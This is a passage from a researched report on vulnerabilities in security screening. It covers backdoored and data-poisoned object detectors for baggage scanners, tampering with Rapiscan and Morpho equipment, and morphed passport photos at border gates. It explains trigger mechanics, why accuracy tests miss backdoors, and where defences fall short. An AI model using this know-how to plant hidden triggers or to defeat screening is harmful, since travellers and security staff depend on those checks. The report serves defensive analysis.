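where x′ is an image that contains the trigger and y′ is the answer the attacker wants. The training procedure treats both sums alike, so the network learns its normal task and the hidden rule together. Poisoning can also be cruder. If someone simply scrambles labels at random, there is no trigger to learn, and the result is a worse detector that a good accuracy test should expose.

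*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) examines the two most common aims of hidden-trigger attacks. In a misclassification attack, the detector gives an object carrying the trigger a label the attacker has chosen. In a disappearance attack, the detector does not report the object. Disappearance is the more direct danger in baggage screening, because a wrong label helps a smuggler only if the detector can also assign harmless labels, such as "laptop" or "bottle".

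### Why an accuracy test misses it

Suppose a clean detector and a backdoored one both miss 10% of threats when the trigger is absent, but the backdoored one misses 95% when the trigger is present. A buyer runs 10,000 bags through each, 100 of them with a threat and none with the trigger. Both detectors miss about 10 threats, and even a million bags would not reveal the difference if none contained the trigger. If 2 of the 100 threats happened to have the trigger beside them, the backdoored detector's expected misses would rise only from 10 to 11.7, which is less than the variation of about 3 that chance typically causes between tests.

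Backdoored detectors can score almost as well as clean ones on images without the trigger. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two versions of the YOLO detector and tested them on 5,000 clean photographs. The largest fall in mAP50 was 0.9 points, and one backdoored model scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart (67.83 against 67.74). The disappearance backdoor in BadDet+ lowered mAP by about one point on two detectors but by six on a third, DINO, which uses a transformer. A buyer might notice a six-point drop, but only by comparing the model with a clean one of the same design, which the customer for a finished product would not normally have.

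### What BadDet+ measured

Dunnett and colleagues first checked earlier claims of success and found many of them inflated. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, a 2022 paper by Luo, Li and colleagues, had judged its disappearance attack by the fall in mAP. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on Faster R-CNN, mAP on images with the trigger was only 3.75 out of 100, but the detector still found more than half of the objects. Duplicate and misplaced boxes had lowered the score, as false detections did in X-Adv.

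An older misclassification attack gave over 99% of triggered objects the attacker's label, but 45% to 76% of them, depending on the detector, also kept their correct label. A weapon with both labels would still set off an alarm.

BadDet+ adds a penalty during training whenever the network confidently recognises an object that carries the trigger. This assumes the attacker controls the training process as well as the data. The table shows the percentage of triggered objects that went undetected. The first two columns of results are for everyday photographs, and the last two are for traffic signs.

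| Detector | 2022 attack, photographs | BadDet+, photographs | BadDet+, trigger added digitally to signs | BadDet+, physical trigger on real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 29 | 97 | 94 | 60 |
| Faster R-CNN | 44 | 98 | 95 | 62 |
| DINO | 98 | 98 | 98 | 85 |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 93 | 66 |

Attack success rates were 13 to 34 percentage points lower with physical triggers than with digital ones, even though the signs stood in plain view. These rates count every object the detector missed, including any it would have missed anyway. This has little effect on the Faster R-CNN results for real signs, since the detector missed only 0.5% of them under the 2022 attack.

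### Changing only the labels

CIS-BA assumes a much weaker attacker, who can alter labels but not images and has no control over training. A dishonest worker at an image-labeling company would have this access. The trigger is a spatial relationship between two ordinary objects, so there is no special pattern to find. Zhao and colleagues changed labels in 1,779 of 118,287 training photographs, or 1.5%.

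The researchers then filmed nine videos with a phone. In the six that varied the light, distance and viewing angle, the attacks succeeded in 98.8% to 99.7% of frames on average. In the three where the objects moved relative to each other, they succeeded in 95.4% to 98.0% on average. The backdoor also activated when it should not have, in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average and in 11% in the worst case.

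The test set's 17,100 frames contain little variety, because they amount to less than five minutes of film at 60 frames per second and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The results show that the backdoor works consistently in a handful of scenes, all with the same two kinds of object.

CIS-BA also conflicts with the conclusion in BadDet+ that poisoned data alone cannot reliably produce a strong backdoor. The detector's design probably explains much of the difference. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, a disappearance attack that altered only the data worked on about 4% of digitally marked traffic signs with Faster R-CNN but on 94% with DINO. *Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN resisted pure data poisoning better than single-stage ones. The BadDet+ conclusion therefore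 holds for some detectors, but a buyer who does not know the design of a scanner's detector cannot rely on it.

### Are these attacks credible outside the laboratory?

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoor attacks on object detectors work in the real world, using traffic signs filmed from moving cars and vehicles filmed from drones. Their published test set has 44 videos and more than 32,000 frames. They found that the usual method, which adds a trigger digitally to training images, did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors, although it works on classifiers that give one label to a whole image. They then developed their own method, which they called "remarkably successful", and concluded that the threat is credible and serious.

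Dunnett and colleagues later tested both methods on physical signs from the same research group, and their results complicate the 2024 study's findings on both disappearance and misclassification. The newer method made only 8% of signs disappear with Faster R-CNN and 55% with DINO, though Dunnett and colleagues had adapted it to a somewhat different goal. The usual digital method did better at misclassification than the 2024 study would suggest. With DINO and YOLOv5, it produced the attacker's label on about 80% of signs, and the models still gave the correct label on only 22%. But Faster R-CNN still gave the correct label on 99%.

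A trigger's position and size also affect whether it works. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with a trigger in one fixed place, then tested the trigger in 144 positions across the image. The average success rate was about 4%. They report much better results after training with varied positions, sizes and viewing angles. An attacker therefore has to prepare for the conditions at the target. None of these studies tested bags on a conveyor, which are difficult because their contents shift and overlap.

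### How close the evidence comes to X-ray and CT

*Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) comes closest to a baggage example. It demonstrates image files that people and software read differently, and one illustration uses a luggage scan to suggest that someone could plant such images in training data. The paper does not train a baggage detector on them, so it shows a way to deceive a person checking a dataset but does not demonstrate a working backdoor.

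Backdoors work with at least one sensor that does not record visible light. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin et al. (2024) attacked detectors for thermal infrared images and reached success rates of up to 98% in both digital tests and outdoor trials. Medical scanners are more similar to airport scanners. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues placed the backdoor in measured data, the raw readings that a computer turns into an image. *Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, examines backdoors in classifiers for chest X-rays.

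A neural network learns from X-ray images in the same way as from photographs, so baggage detectors are unlikely to be immune to hidden triggers. It is much less certain how well a trigger would work in a real scanner. It would have to show up in X-rays, which rules out most surface patterns that work on cameras, and remain recognisable among other objects. CT adds a reconstruction step, and no one appears to have measured how this affects a trigger in baggage.

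### Where a screening model could pick up a backdoor

Public datasets are the most accessible route for planting a trigger. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories explain that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling data is expensive. Velayudhan and colleagues, for example, offer their baggage scans, code and trained models for download. Nobody appears to have reported tampering with any public baggage dataset. The idea that a tampered dataset could corrupt an airport product is an inference, since it depends on what data vendors train on.

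Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious pretrained models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that similar ones were still turning up a year later. These files ran hostile code on the computer that loaded them. They show that attackers upload models for others to download, but they are not evidence that anyone has hidden a backdoor in a detection model this way. In experiments, Ma and colleagues showed that a pretrained model can carry such a backdoor. Their attack succeeded 78% of the time on average when delivered in a pretrained model, compared with nearly 100% in most videos when the attacker supplied the training data or trained the customer's model.

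Smith and Ingram also cite experiments in which the backdoor becomes active only after a developer compresses the model to run on smaller hardware. A buyer who inspects the original model would find nothing wrong, so any inspection needs to cover the version that runs on the scanner.

The industry plans to use algorithms from outside suppliers. TSA (2023) wrote in its open architecture roadmap that it wanted to work with more small businesses and universities. It has demonstrated detection algorithms from scanner manufacturers and third parties at a test facility in Virginia. Defense Daily reported that the manufacturer Smiths Detection was ready to integrate other companies' algorithms and that Europe was about to allow them in existing checkpoint CT scanners. TSA acknowledges in its roadmap for checked baggage that it must strengthen its cybersecurity requirements before it can implement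 open architecture. There is no public case of a supplier delivering a backdoored screening algorithm, whether deliberately or by accident.

TSA has replaced the algorithm on body scanners already in use, so update channels exist. Smith and Ingram warn that attackers can exploit an insecure update process, citing a malicious package published in late 2022 under the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The package stole usernames and files but did not alter models. An attacker with that kind of access to a scanner might not bother altering the model, because ordinary malware could hide a scan when the person being scanned gives a signal.

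Real cases are scarce outside airports too. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) collects 23 case studies, some real and some theoretical, and lists the shortage of real ones as a limit on its conclusions.

### What the defences have achieved

Smith and Ingram recommend that organisations check models with cryptographic checksums or digital signatures, audit third-party contributions and test models in isolation. A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since the supplier signed it, but does not rule out a backdoor inserted before signing.

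Reviewers can also look for sabotage earlier, by checking the training labels. If an attacker has altered 1.5% of images, as in CIS-BA, a random sample of 200 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer might still mistake it for an honest error, since annotators also overlook objects, so a second independent set of labels would help. Relabelling would not help against some attacks, because Doan and colleagues report that their method also works when every label is correct.

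Backdoor scanning examines the finished model. The usual technique, trigger inversion, searches for a small change to clean images that makes the model misbehave consistently. If it finds a suspiciously small one, the model probably has a backdoor. In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues explain that this is harder for detectors than for classifiers because a detector returns many boxes, and the scanning tool has to account for which of them an attack might affect. Zhao and colleagues argue that DJANGO, a tool of this type, cannot find their backdoor because it looks for a compact visual pattern, while their trigger is a relationship between objects. The argument is convincing, but they give no detection rate to support it.

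Detector Cleanse, which looks for suspicious inputs while the detector is running, flagged 5 of 30 triggered images in the misclassification attack and 1 of 30 in the disappearance attack. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the detector showed nothing unusual. *Phantom*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, reports another backdoor that is based on interactions between objects and remains effective under existing defences. *Test Time Backdoor Detection* (2025), a more recent detection method than Detector Cleanse, relies on the observation that the detector's confidence in a triggered object barely changes when the background does. It was tested on everyday photographs and synthetic traffic signs, and would need new tests on X-ray images, where the background overlaps the object.

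Retraining a model on clean data weakens a backdoor but does not reliably remove it. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their traffic-sign models on 50 or 100 clean images, repeating each test ten times with a different selection of images. Before retraining, the disappearance attack succeeded on at least 84% of digitally marked signs. Afterwards, it still succeeded on more than 40% in most cases. A scanner manufacturer could use far more than 100 clean images, but the study does not show how much that would help. Training a new model from scratch would get rid of a backdoor that came with downloaded weights, but if the training labels are corrupted, the new model will learn the backdoor again.

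## Security examinations of real scanners

The clearest public evidence on tampering with installed scanners comes from 2014. That year, a university team and two researchers from the security company Qualys, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, separately reported what they had found inside screening machines bought on the open market.

### A month's work on a body scanner

*Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues, 2014) examined the Rapiscan Secure 1000, which imaged people with X-rays that bounced back from the body. TSA used this model from 2009 to 2013 and removed it after delays in adding automated detection. The scanners then went to jails, courthouses and other government buildings, according to the team's web page, *Frequently Asked Questions*.

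The researchers bought their machine from an eBay seller, who had bought it at a surplus auction from a US government facility in Europe. The machine dated from about 2006 and had never been used. It came with manuals and detailed circuit diagrams, which made it much easier to work out how the software operated.

The Secure 1000 consists of a scanner unit and a console, an ordinary PC on which the operator views the image. The PC had no electronic access controls, and nothing checked that its software was genuine. A locked cabinet protected it, but the researchers picked the lock in under ten seconds.

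They then spent about one person-month writing a replacement for the console program that looked and worked exactly like the original. The replacement secretly saved a copy of every scan. It also searched each scan for a prearranged signal. When it found the signal, it showed the operator a harmless stored image instead of the real one, and it displayed all other scans normally.

Most body scanners now show the operator an outline of a person with marks where the software suspects an object. Mowery and colleagues point out that malware on such a machine could delete the marks without needing a substitute image. They did not build this version, but the argument is sound, because any program that controls what appears on the screen can leave something out. The argument also applies to baggage screening, especially under alarm-only viewing.

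An accuracy test would miss this kind of tampering, just as it would miss a trained-in backdoor. But tampering is easier to find by other means, because a technician can compare the installed program with a trusted copy, and any difference is suspicious. This comparison may not reveal a trained-in backdoor, since the trusted copy may contain it too.

### Why the small controller resisted attack

The scanner unit has its own small computer, which controls the X-ray tube and the moving parts. The researchers wrote firmware for it that disabled every safety interlock and could have concentrated the radiation of a whole scan on one spot. But they could install this firmware only by opening the unit and replacing a chip. They searched extensively for a way in through the cable from the console and found none.

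TechNewsWorld's *Security Researchers Lay Bare TSA Body Scanner Flaws* reported that the team had found a way to raise the radiation dose but did not mention that obstacle.

The controller resisted attack because it had a small attack surface. Its firmware was smaller than 32 kilobytes and accepted only a handful of simple commands. Only one function stored incoming data, and it checked the length correctly. The firmware then processed the data in place, which avoided copying errors that could corrupt memory. The console could request a scan or return the tube to its starting position, but it had no command to move the tube to a chosen height.

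Mowery and colleagues were still uneasy about the design because the firmware has to override the interlocks briefly at the start of each scan, so anyone who did replace the firmware could keep the interlocks switched off. They recommended removing the override.

This success has limited relevance to missed weapons. The controller protected people from excess radiation but had no direct control over the image, which went to the infected console. To protect detection in the same way, a manufacturer would have to isolate the software that analyses and displays the scan. That software is much harder to keep small, because today's detectors are large neural networks running on Linux or Windows.

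### Artificial threats on the Rapiscan 522B

In February 2014, Rios and McCorkle presented their work on the Rapiscan 522B, a baggage X-ray machine. According to Dark Reading's *TSA Carry-On Baggage Scanners Easy To Hack* (2014), they had bought it second-hand and found that it ran Windows 98, stored passwords unencrypted and had a weak login. They paid $300 to a reseller who thought the machine was broken, according to FileHippo News' *Researchers Say Airport X-Ray Scanners Can Be Hacked*.

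Their main concern was threat image projection, which supervisors control. An attacker who gained a supervisor's access could cover the image of a real bag with an image of a clean one, or add a weapon to the image of an innocent passenger's bag as a diversion. TSA required this feature on its baggage scanners, so the machine would already contain most of the code needed for either attack.

Rios and McCorkle established that someone at the machine could get past its login and reach a feature designed to alter images. The published accounts do not show that they hid a real weapon from a working screener. In *Hacking The Airport Security Scanner*, the security company Kaspersky, which hosted the conference, describes the substitution as "theoretically possible" and adds that the pair had tested one older machine and that airports have other layers of security. Rios and McCorkle had seen no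 evidence that TSA's carry-on scanners were connected to the internet.

According to FileHippo News, Rapiscan said that the password flaw did not exist and that the researchers' machine was probably misconfigured. Rapiscan also said that an algorithm prevented anyone from projecting an oversized weapon onto a bag. Testing a second machine could have settled the dispute over the password flaw. The algorithm's protection depends on where it runs, because an attacker who can modify the program that contains the algorithm can remove it. Dark Reading wrote at the time that Rapiscan's baggage scanners were still in most airports, although TSA had cancelled the contract.

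### Fixed passwords in a trace detector

The pair also examined the Itemiser 3, a trace detector made by Morpho. In July 2014, ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, published an advisory on their findings, *Morpho Itemiser 3 Hard-Coded Credential* (2014). Version 8.17 of the software contained fixed administrator passwords. Anyone who knew one could change the device's settings and files, including over a network. ICS-CERT judged that an attacker would need little skill and gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0. It knew of no public exploit. Morpho had decided not to fix the flaw "at this time".

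The score describes how easily and how completely an attacker could take over the device. It does not estimate the chance that explosives would get through a checkpoint, which depends on where the detector sits, what it connects to and what other screening follows.

Rios (2014) explains in *Pulling the Curtain on Airport Security* that manufacturers leave such passwords in place because technicians use them for maintenance, and because other software, procedures and training courses come to depend on them over time. The Itemiser 3 had two privileged accounts that did not appear in its user menu, so an owner checking that menu would have missed them. Rios calls these accounts "backdoors", a term also used for hidden behaviour in a trained model, which is a different problem.

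The Itemiser 3 never reached US checkpoints. Infosecurity Magazine's *BlackHat 2014* (2014) reports that TSA accepted it for laboratory testing but did not qualify it for field use, and that newer models run different firmware and are very unlikely to share the flaw. However, *The TSA's explosives sniffers have a major security flaw*, an article on an unofficial copy of The Verge's website, reports that TSA had since deployed a later model, the Itemiser DX, and that Rios believed it had the same kind of technician password. Both could be right, since new firmware can contain a new fixed password. ICS-CERT's advisory covers only the Itemiser 3.

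### What TSA's reply leaves unsettled

TSA replied that its machines differed from the ones the researchers had bought. In a statement that FileHippo News quotes from Wired, a spokesman said TSA's version of the 522B was not for sale, the agency did not use the commercial threat image projection software, and its 522Bs were not networked. TSA also removed its own software before disposing of a machine. In August the same spokesman told TechNewsWorld that a "rigorous testing and evaluation process" identified security risks in the technology TSA bought.

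Documents that Mowery and colleagues consulted suggested that the airport version of the Secure 1000 ran on Windows rather than MS-DOS, used different operator software from the unit they tested, and had a separate workstation connected by a dedicated network. Their replacement program would not have run on the airport version unchanged, and an attacker would have had to repeat much of their work.

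But a different version may have the same weaknesses. Rios told TechNewsWorld that he had found obvious flaws in scanners from three manufacturers, and that they were too deep for TSA's own libraries and settings to fix. His argument is convincing if TSA had added its image library to an otherwise standard product, but much less so if it had replaced the operating system and the login. TSA has not said publicly which parts it changed.

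Rios offered two explanations for the agency's response. Either TSA did not know about the flaws, or it had fixed its own machines without telling the manufacturers, which left other customers exposed. It is also possible that TSA's versions never contained these flaws, and the public evidence is not enough to determine which of the three explanations is correct.

Mowery and colleagues faced the same objection about the Secure 1000 and answered that its main weaknesses came from its physics, so they would affect every version. That is a good answer for the imaging weaknesses, but it doesn't support the claim that their malware would have worked on an airport machine, because the software differed.

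To settle the matter, independent researchers would have to examine a machine in TSA's configuration. The team's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests following California, which in 2007 gave experts confidential access to its voting machines and let them publish their findings without the sensitive details. When Mowery and colleagues wrote, they knew of no public TSA-commissioned study that considered the software security of body scanners. TSA has since developed cybersecurity requirements for screening equipment.

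### What an attacker needs after installation

Tampering with an installed machine requires access to it, knowledge of how it works, and a way to stay unnoticed.

Operators and maintenance staff have access to the machines as part of their work, and an outsider might need only a short time alone with an unprotected one. European authorities consider maintenance one of the main dangers. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity authorities of EU member states, assessed the risks to detection equipment at airports, ports and border crossings. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) lists the assessment's highest-ranked risks as dependence on a few manufacturers, access during maintenance or installation (including remote access), and malware. The rankings reflect expert judgements about 13 scenarios,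 not counts of attacks. The assessment also found that EU countries lacked a common approach, and that equipment at airports and ports was already more closely integrated into larger computer systems than equipment elsewhere.

Other devices can also give attackers a route to scanners. Rios found that about 6,000 staff time clocks, of a type TSA used, were exposed on the internet. Two were at major airports, and San Francisco's airport removed its clock. Rios did not show that anyone could get from a clock to a scanner, but a scanner with no internet connection of its own may share a network with a device that has one.

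Mowery and colleagues concluded that replacing a scanner's console software is practical only for someone who has a scanner to study, and that keeping the machines away from attackers might be an effective defence. They doubted that this defence would work for the Secure 1000, because another was on sale on eBay for months after they bought theirs. TSA's practice of wiping its machines helps, but it does not cover units sold by courts, prisons or foreign airports.

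Staying unnoticed may have been the easiest part of an attack in 2014. The replacement program looked identical to the original, and Rios argued that TSA's operators lacked the expertise to recognise a compromised device. The usual defences address some parts of an attack better than others.

| What the attacker needs | Signed software | Separated components | Physical locks and seals |
|---|---|---|---|
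| Access | Refuses an altered program, even from someone at the keyboard | Confines a break-in to one part | Delay an outsider, but not a technician with a key |
| Knowledge | Does not stop anyone studying the program | Gives the attacker several systems to learn | Protect installed machines, but not those sold second-hand |
| A way to stay unnoticed | Reveals an altered file when the check fails | Allows one part to check the records of another | Can show that someone has opened the cabinet |

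To sign a finished program, the manufacturer runs it through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The manufacturer then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The scanner holds a matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. At start-up, the scanner recalculates the fingerprint and runs the program only if the signature matches. This check would have stopped the replacement console program if the checking code was in memory the researchers could not rewrite.

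A signature check covers only the files the manufacturer has signed. If the alarm threshold or the library of artificial threats is in an unsigned file, an attacker can edit it and the program will still pass the check. The check will not flag a fixed maintenance password either, because the password is part of the genuine software. A check at start-up does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the program while it is running.

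Checks on separate systems can cover some of these gaps. Suppose the detection computer sends a record of every alarm to an independent log, and the screener's display reports every alarm it has shown. If the log contains 10,000 alarms and the display has shown 9,999, someone can look up the missing one. This method fails if the malware is in the detection computer, because the computer would then send no record. Sending the raw scan to a second detector on separate hardware would cover that case but cost more.

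The lock on the Secure 1000 was opened in ten seconds, which suggests that locks are the weakest of these defences on their own. They are more useful with seals and a record of each maintenance visit, because staff then know when to check the software again.

### Whether AI lowers the cost

On 26 May 2026, ACI EUROPE, the European airports' association, published its *Open Letter on the Emergence of “Mythos”-Class AI Cyber Capabilities*. The letter uses the name, which comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for AI systems that can find, combine and exploit software flaws without human help. ACI EUROPE told suppliers to list the components in their software, disclose and fix flaws quickly, and use similar AI to search new and existing products. The letter does not mention screening equipment or present test results, so it is evidence of the industry's concern rather than of a particular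 weakness in scanners.

Independent assessments support part of that concern. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure how much the model helped to find them in practice.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), says that AI can speed up the reverse engineering of legacy systems and the discovery of flaws in them, but that isolation, monitoring and gradual replacement can still protect them. It also reports that one unnamed organisation went from about 80 catalogued vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 to almost 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day with the newest AI tools. One organisation's figures are little guide to how many flaws a scanner contains.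 ENISA expected that openly downloadable models might reach similar abilities within 9 to 12 months, so restricting access to the leading models would give manufacturers only a short head start.

Apparently no one has published a test of such a model on screening equipment. Still, AI would probably have shortened the month that Mowery and colleagues spent on the console program, since most of that work was understanding existing code and writing a copy. It would have helped less with the Itemiser's passwords or the 522B's login, which one or two people found on a small budget. Its effect on the controller is harder to judge. A better search might find a flaw that the researchers missed, but a program of under 32 kilobytes has few places for one, and its manufacturer could use the same tools to check all of it.

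AI also does not speed up some of the attacker's work. Suppose that obtaining a machine and getting access to one at a checkpoint takes three months (an invented figure), and the software takes one. If AI cuts the software work by 90%, the total falls from 4 months to 3.1. The proportional reduction is much larger if the attacker can reach the scanner over a network, because then most of the work is software. TSA could say in 2014 that its 522Bs were not networked, but many newer machines are networked for remote image review and maintenance, so AI-assisted attacks are a greater threat to them.

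Manufacturers have some advantages over attackers because they have the source code and can look for flaws before a machine leaves the factory. But finding a flaw does not fix it, as Morpho's decision on the Itemiser shows. ENISA considers sorting and repairing flaws a tighter bottleneck than finding them, and it warns that more frequent updates may cause more outages. A faulty update could close a screening lane. Delaying an update is also risky, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong with the old version. A scanner that needs official approval before it can install an update stays exposed while it waits, and AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit the flaw.

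## Tests of attacks on face recognition at borders

Travellers have passed through automatic border gates using morphed passport photographs, each blended from two people's faces. Attacks on face recognition have thus worked against equipment in daily use. Nobody has publicly shown the same for baggage detectors. Testing is also more advanced for face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly evaluates face software on images that the software's developers have never seen.

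### How a gate compares two faces

At a typical border gate, the traveller puts a passport on a reader and faces a camera. The gate checks the digital signature on the passport's chip, reads the photograph stored there and takes a live picture. It converts both pictures into templates, compares them and opens if the similarity score passes a threshold. Grother, Ngan and Watson note in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 NIST slide deck, that these scores are not probabilities and follow no standard scale, so a threshold that suits one vendor's software may be useless for another's.

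An impostor who simply borrows a stranger's passport has little chance of passing face recognition. One US company's software, set to accept one pair of strangers in a million, wrongly rejected 28% of photo pairs showing the same person in 2017 and under 0.2% in 2023. Relatives are harder to tell apart. Two leading algorithms matched Ngan with her sister, giving the pair similarity scores that fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers would reach.

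Attackers can do better than borrow a passport, and they have four possible targets.

- The enrolled photograph: an applicant submits a manipulated picture, and the passport authority puts it in a genuine document.
- The face shown to the camera: someone wears a mask or make-up, or holds up a photograph or a screen. This is a presentation attack.
- The data stream: someone feeds a digital image into the system in place of the camera's output. This is an injection attack.
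- The stored record: someone with access to a database replaces the reference photograph or template.

The chip's signature lets a gate detect a photograph altered after issue. ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), an international standard, notes that replacing the printed picture in the booklet does not change the one on the chip. The swap might fool an officer, but not a gate that reads the chip. Gallery searches such as Touchless ID rely instead on the security of the database.

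### Why one passport can match two people

A signature does not protect against a false photograph that the authority itself signed. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) illustrated this problem with a wanted man who cannot use his own passport and a friend who is not wanted. The friend applies for a passport with a picture blended from both faces. The authority issues a genuine passport in the friend's name, and either man can travel on it. According to *Face Morphing Attacks*, a conference talk had raised the possibility in 2004 and a draft ISO standard had listed it in 2009, but the 2014 paper was the first to demonstrate it.

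A simplified calculation shows why the software accepts both men. Treat each template as an arrow of length 1, and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows. If the two men's templates have similarity c, an arrow halfway between them has similarity √((1 + c)/2) with each. For strangers c is about 0, so the halfway arrow scores about 0.71 against both. A live picture never reproduces the enrolled template exactly. If two genuine pictures of one person score g, the morph scores roughly

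g·√((1 + c)/2)

In an example with an invented threshold of 0.4 and an invented score of 0.8 for genuine travellers, strangers score about 0. A morph of two men scores 0.57 with either man, so the gate opens for both. Real morphs usually score lower because they blend pictures rather than templates.

The formula also helps to explain why more accurate systems were more vulnerable to morphs in NIST results. *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* (Busch, 2025) cites these results and calls the pattern the morphing attack paradox. With an older matcher that gave genuine pairs only 0.5, the same morph would score 0.35 and fail. Software that copes better with ageing and bad lighting gives genuine pairs higher scores, but it also gives morphs higher scores. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would stop the morph in the example, but would also turn away genuine travellers with old or poor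 photographs.

It is unclear whether matchers are becoming more resistant to morphs. Ngan told a workshop in May 2026 that the ordinary miss rates of software from five leading developers had fallen greatly over seven years, but its resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Annalisa Franco, one of the three who described the attack in 2014, was somewhat more hopeful at the same event. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that her early results suggest face recognition systems are getting better at handling morphs. NIST's finding deserves more weight for now because it covers seven years of commercial software.

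### Cases that police have found

In 2018, a member of a German activist group obtained a passport with a morphed photo that included the face of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Criminals later used the same method. Busch reports that Slovenian police detected more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in the 12 months to September 2021. Travellers had paid between €15,000 and €30,000, and some had already passed through automatic gates by the time a Polish border guard caught one of them, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*.

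Grother and colleagues cite a 2020 talk that gave a figure of more than 1,000 reported cases across the EU. A poll at a NIST conference that year suggests that detection varies widely. Asked about the previous five years, 61% of those who answered said their country or organisation had found 1 to 10 morphs, and 15% said more than 500, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*. Several people from one country may have reported the same cases, so the answers cannot be added up to give a total.

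Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother (2025) write in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that ordinary border and immigration work revealed the known cases. The police figures are a minimum, because a morph that succeeds at a gate looks like any other crossing.

### Detection with one photograph or two

A passport office usually has only the applicant's photograph. It can use single-image detection, which searches the photograph for traces left by morphing software, such as odd skin texture or flaws around the eyes. A border gate also has a live picture of the traveller, so it can use differential detection, which compares the two pictures for signs that the passport photograph also contains another person's features.

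NIST summarised the best results for both kinds of detector in August 2025. A single-image detector can catch up to 100% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1% if its developers trained it on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the figure can fall to well below 40%. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across all the morphing methods tested. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that caught about 72% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

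| | Single-image | Differential |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | The suspect photograph | The suspect photograph and a trusted one |
| Natural place | Passport office | Border gate |
| Best case | Up to 100% caught at 1% false alarms | 72–90% caught, depending on the morphs |
| Main weakness | Unfamiliar morphing software | Ageing and other changes in the traveller's face |

The false alarm rate matters a great deal when comparing such claims. Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging* reports that single-image detectors in the European research project iMARS missed no more than 10% of morphs. The project's target allowed false alarms on up to 8% of genuine photographs, which weakens the comparison with NIST's apparently far worse result on unfamiliar morphs. At that rate, an office with 10,000 applications a day might have to investigate 800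 of them. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, updated in January 2026, ranks detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 30 investigations a day at the same office.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a border gate. If 10,000 travellers pass in a day and one carries a morph, the detector raises about 100 false alarms and has a 72% chance of catching the morph. Ngan suggested that operators might first run detectors in the background and investigate flagged cases later. That would avoid delays and show how common morphs are, but flagged travellers would have crossed the border before anyone investigated them.

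### NIST's guidance for operators

NISTIR 8584, guidance by Ngan and Grother, deals mainly with how to set a morph detector and what to do after an alarm. A passport office that considers morphs rare might set the threshold so that staff can review every alarm. For remote applications, an agency could accept more false alarms and send flagged applicants to an office where staff can photograph them.

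At gates, the detector's false alarms add to the matcher's false rejections. Ngan and Grother suggest that an operator could compensate by making the matcher slightly less strict, although it would then accept more impostors. They do not spell out that a lower matching threshold may also admit morphs that the old one would have rejected, which would cancel part of the detector's benefit.

They also suggest that a gate could skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person. This would reduce false alarms, but the gate would also need to check the date of issue, because a passport issued before the country started doing this could still contain a morph.

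After an alarm at a gate, an officer should take a new, high-quality picture of the traveller and compare it with both the passport photograph and the picture taken at the gate. The new picture and the gate picture should match very well because they were taken on the same day. If the new picture matches a recent passport photograph poorly, the passport photograph may be a morph. If the passport is nearly ten years old, ageing could explain the poor match. Fingerprints or an iris image in the passport can provide stronger evidence, because officials often collect them in person.

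Passport offices may be able to use face search to detect morphed photographs. *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms*, by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, describes a method that uses a renewal photograph to search a database already holding the applicant's earlier pictures. An unaltered photograph should match those pictures with a very high score. A morph tends to score lower, and the search may also return the second person if that person is in the database. Ngan and colleagues trained a small neural network on the two highest scores from each search. In a proof of concept, it achieved lower false alarm rates than conventional differential detectors. The method is attractive because many passport offices already run such searches, but it is weaker for first applications, when the database may hold no earlier picture of either person.

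### What the ISO standard measures

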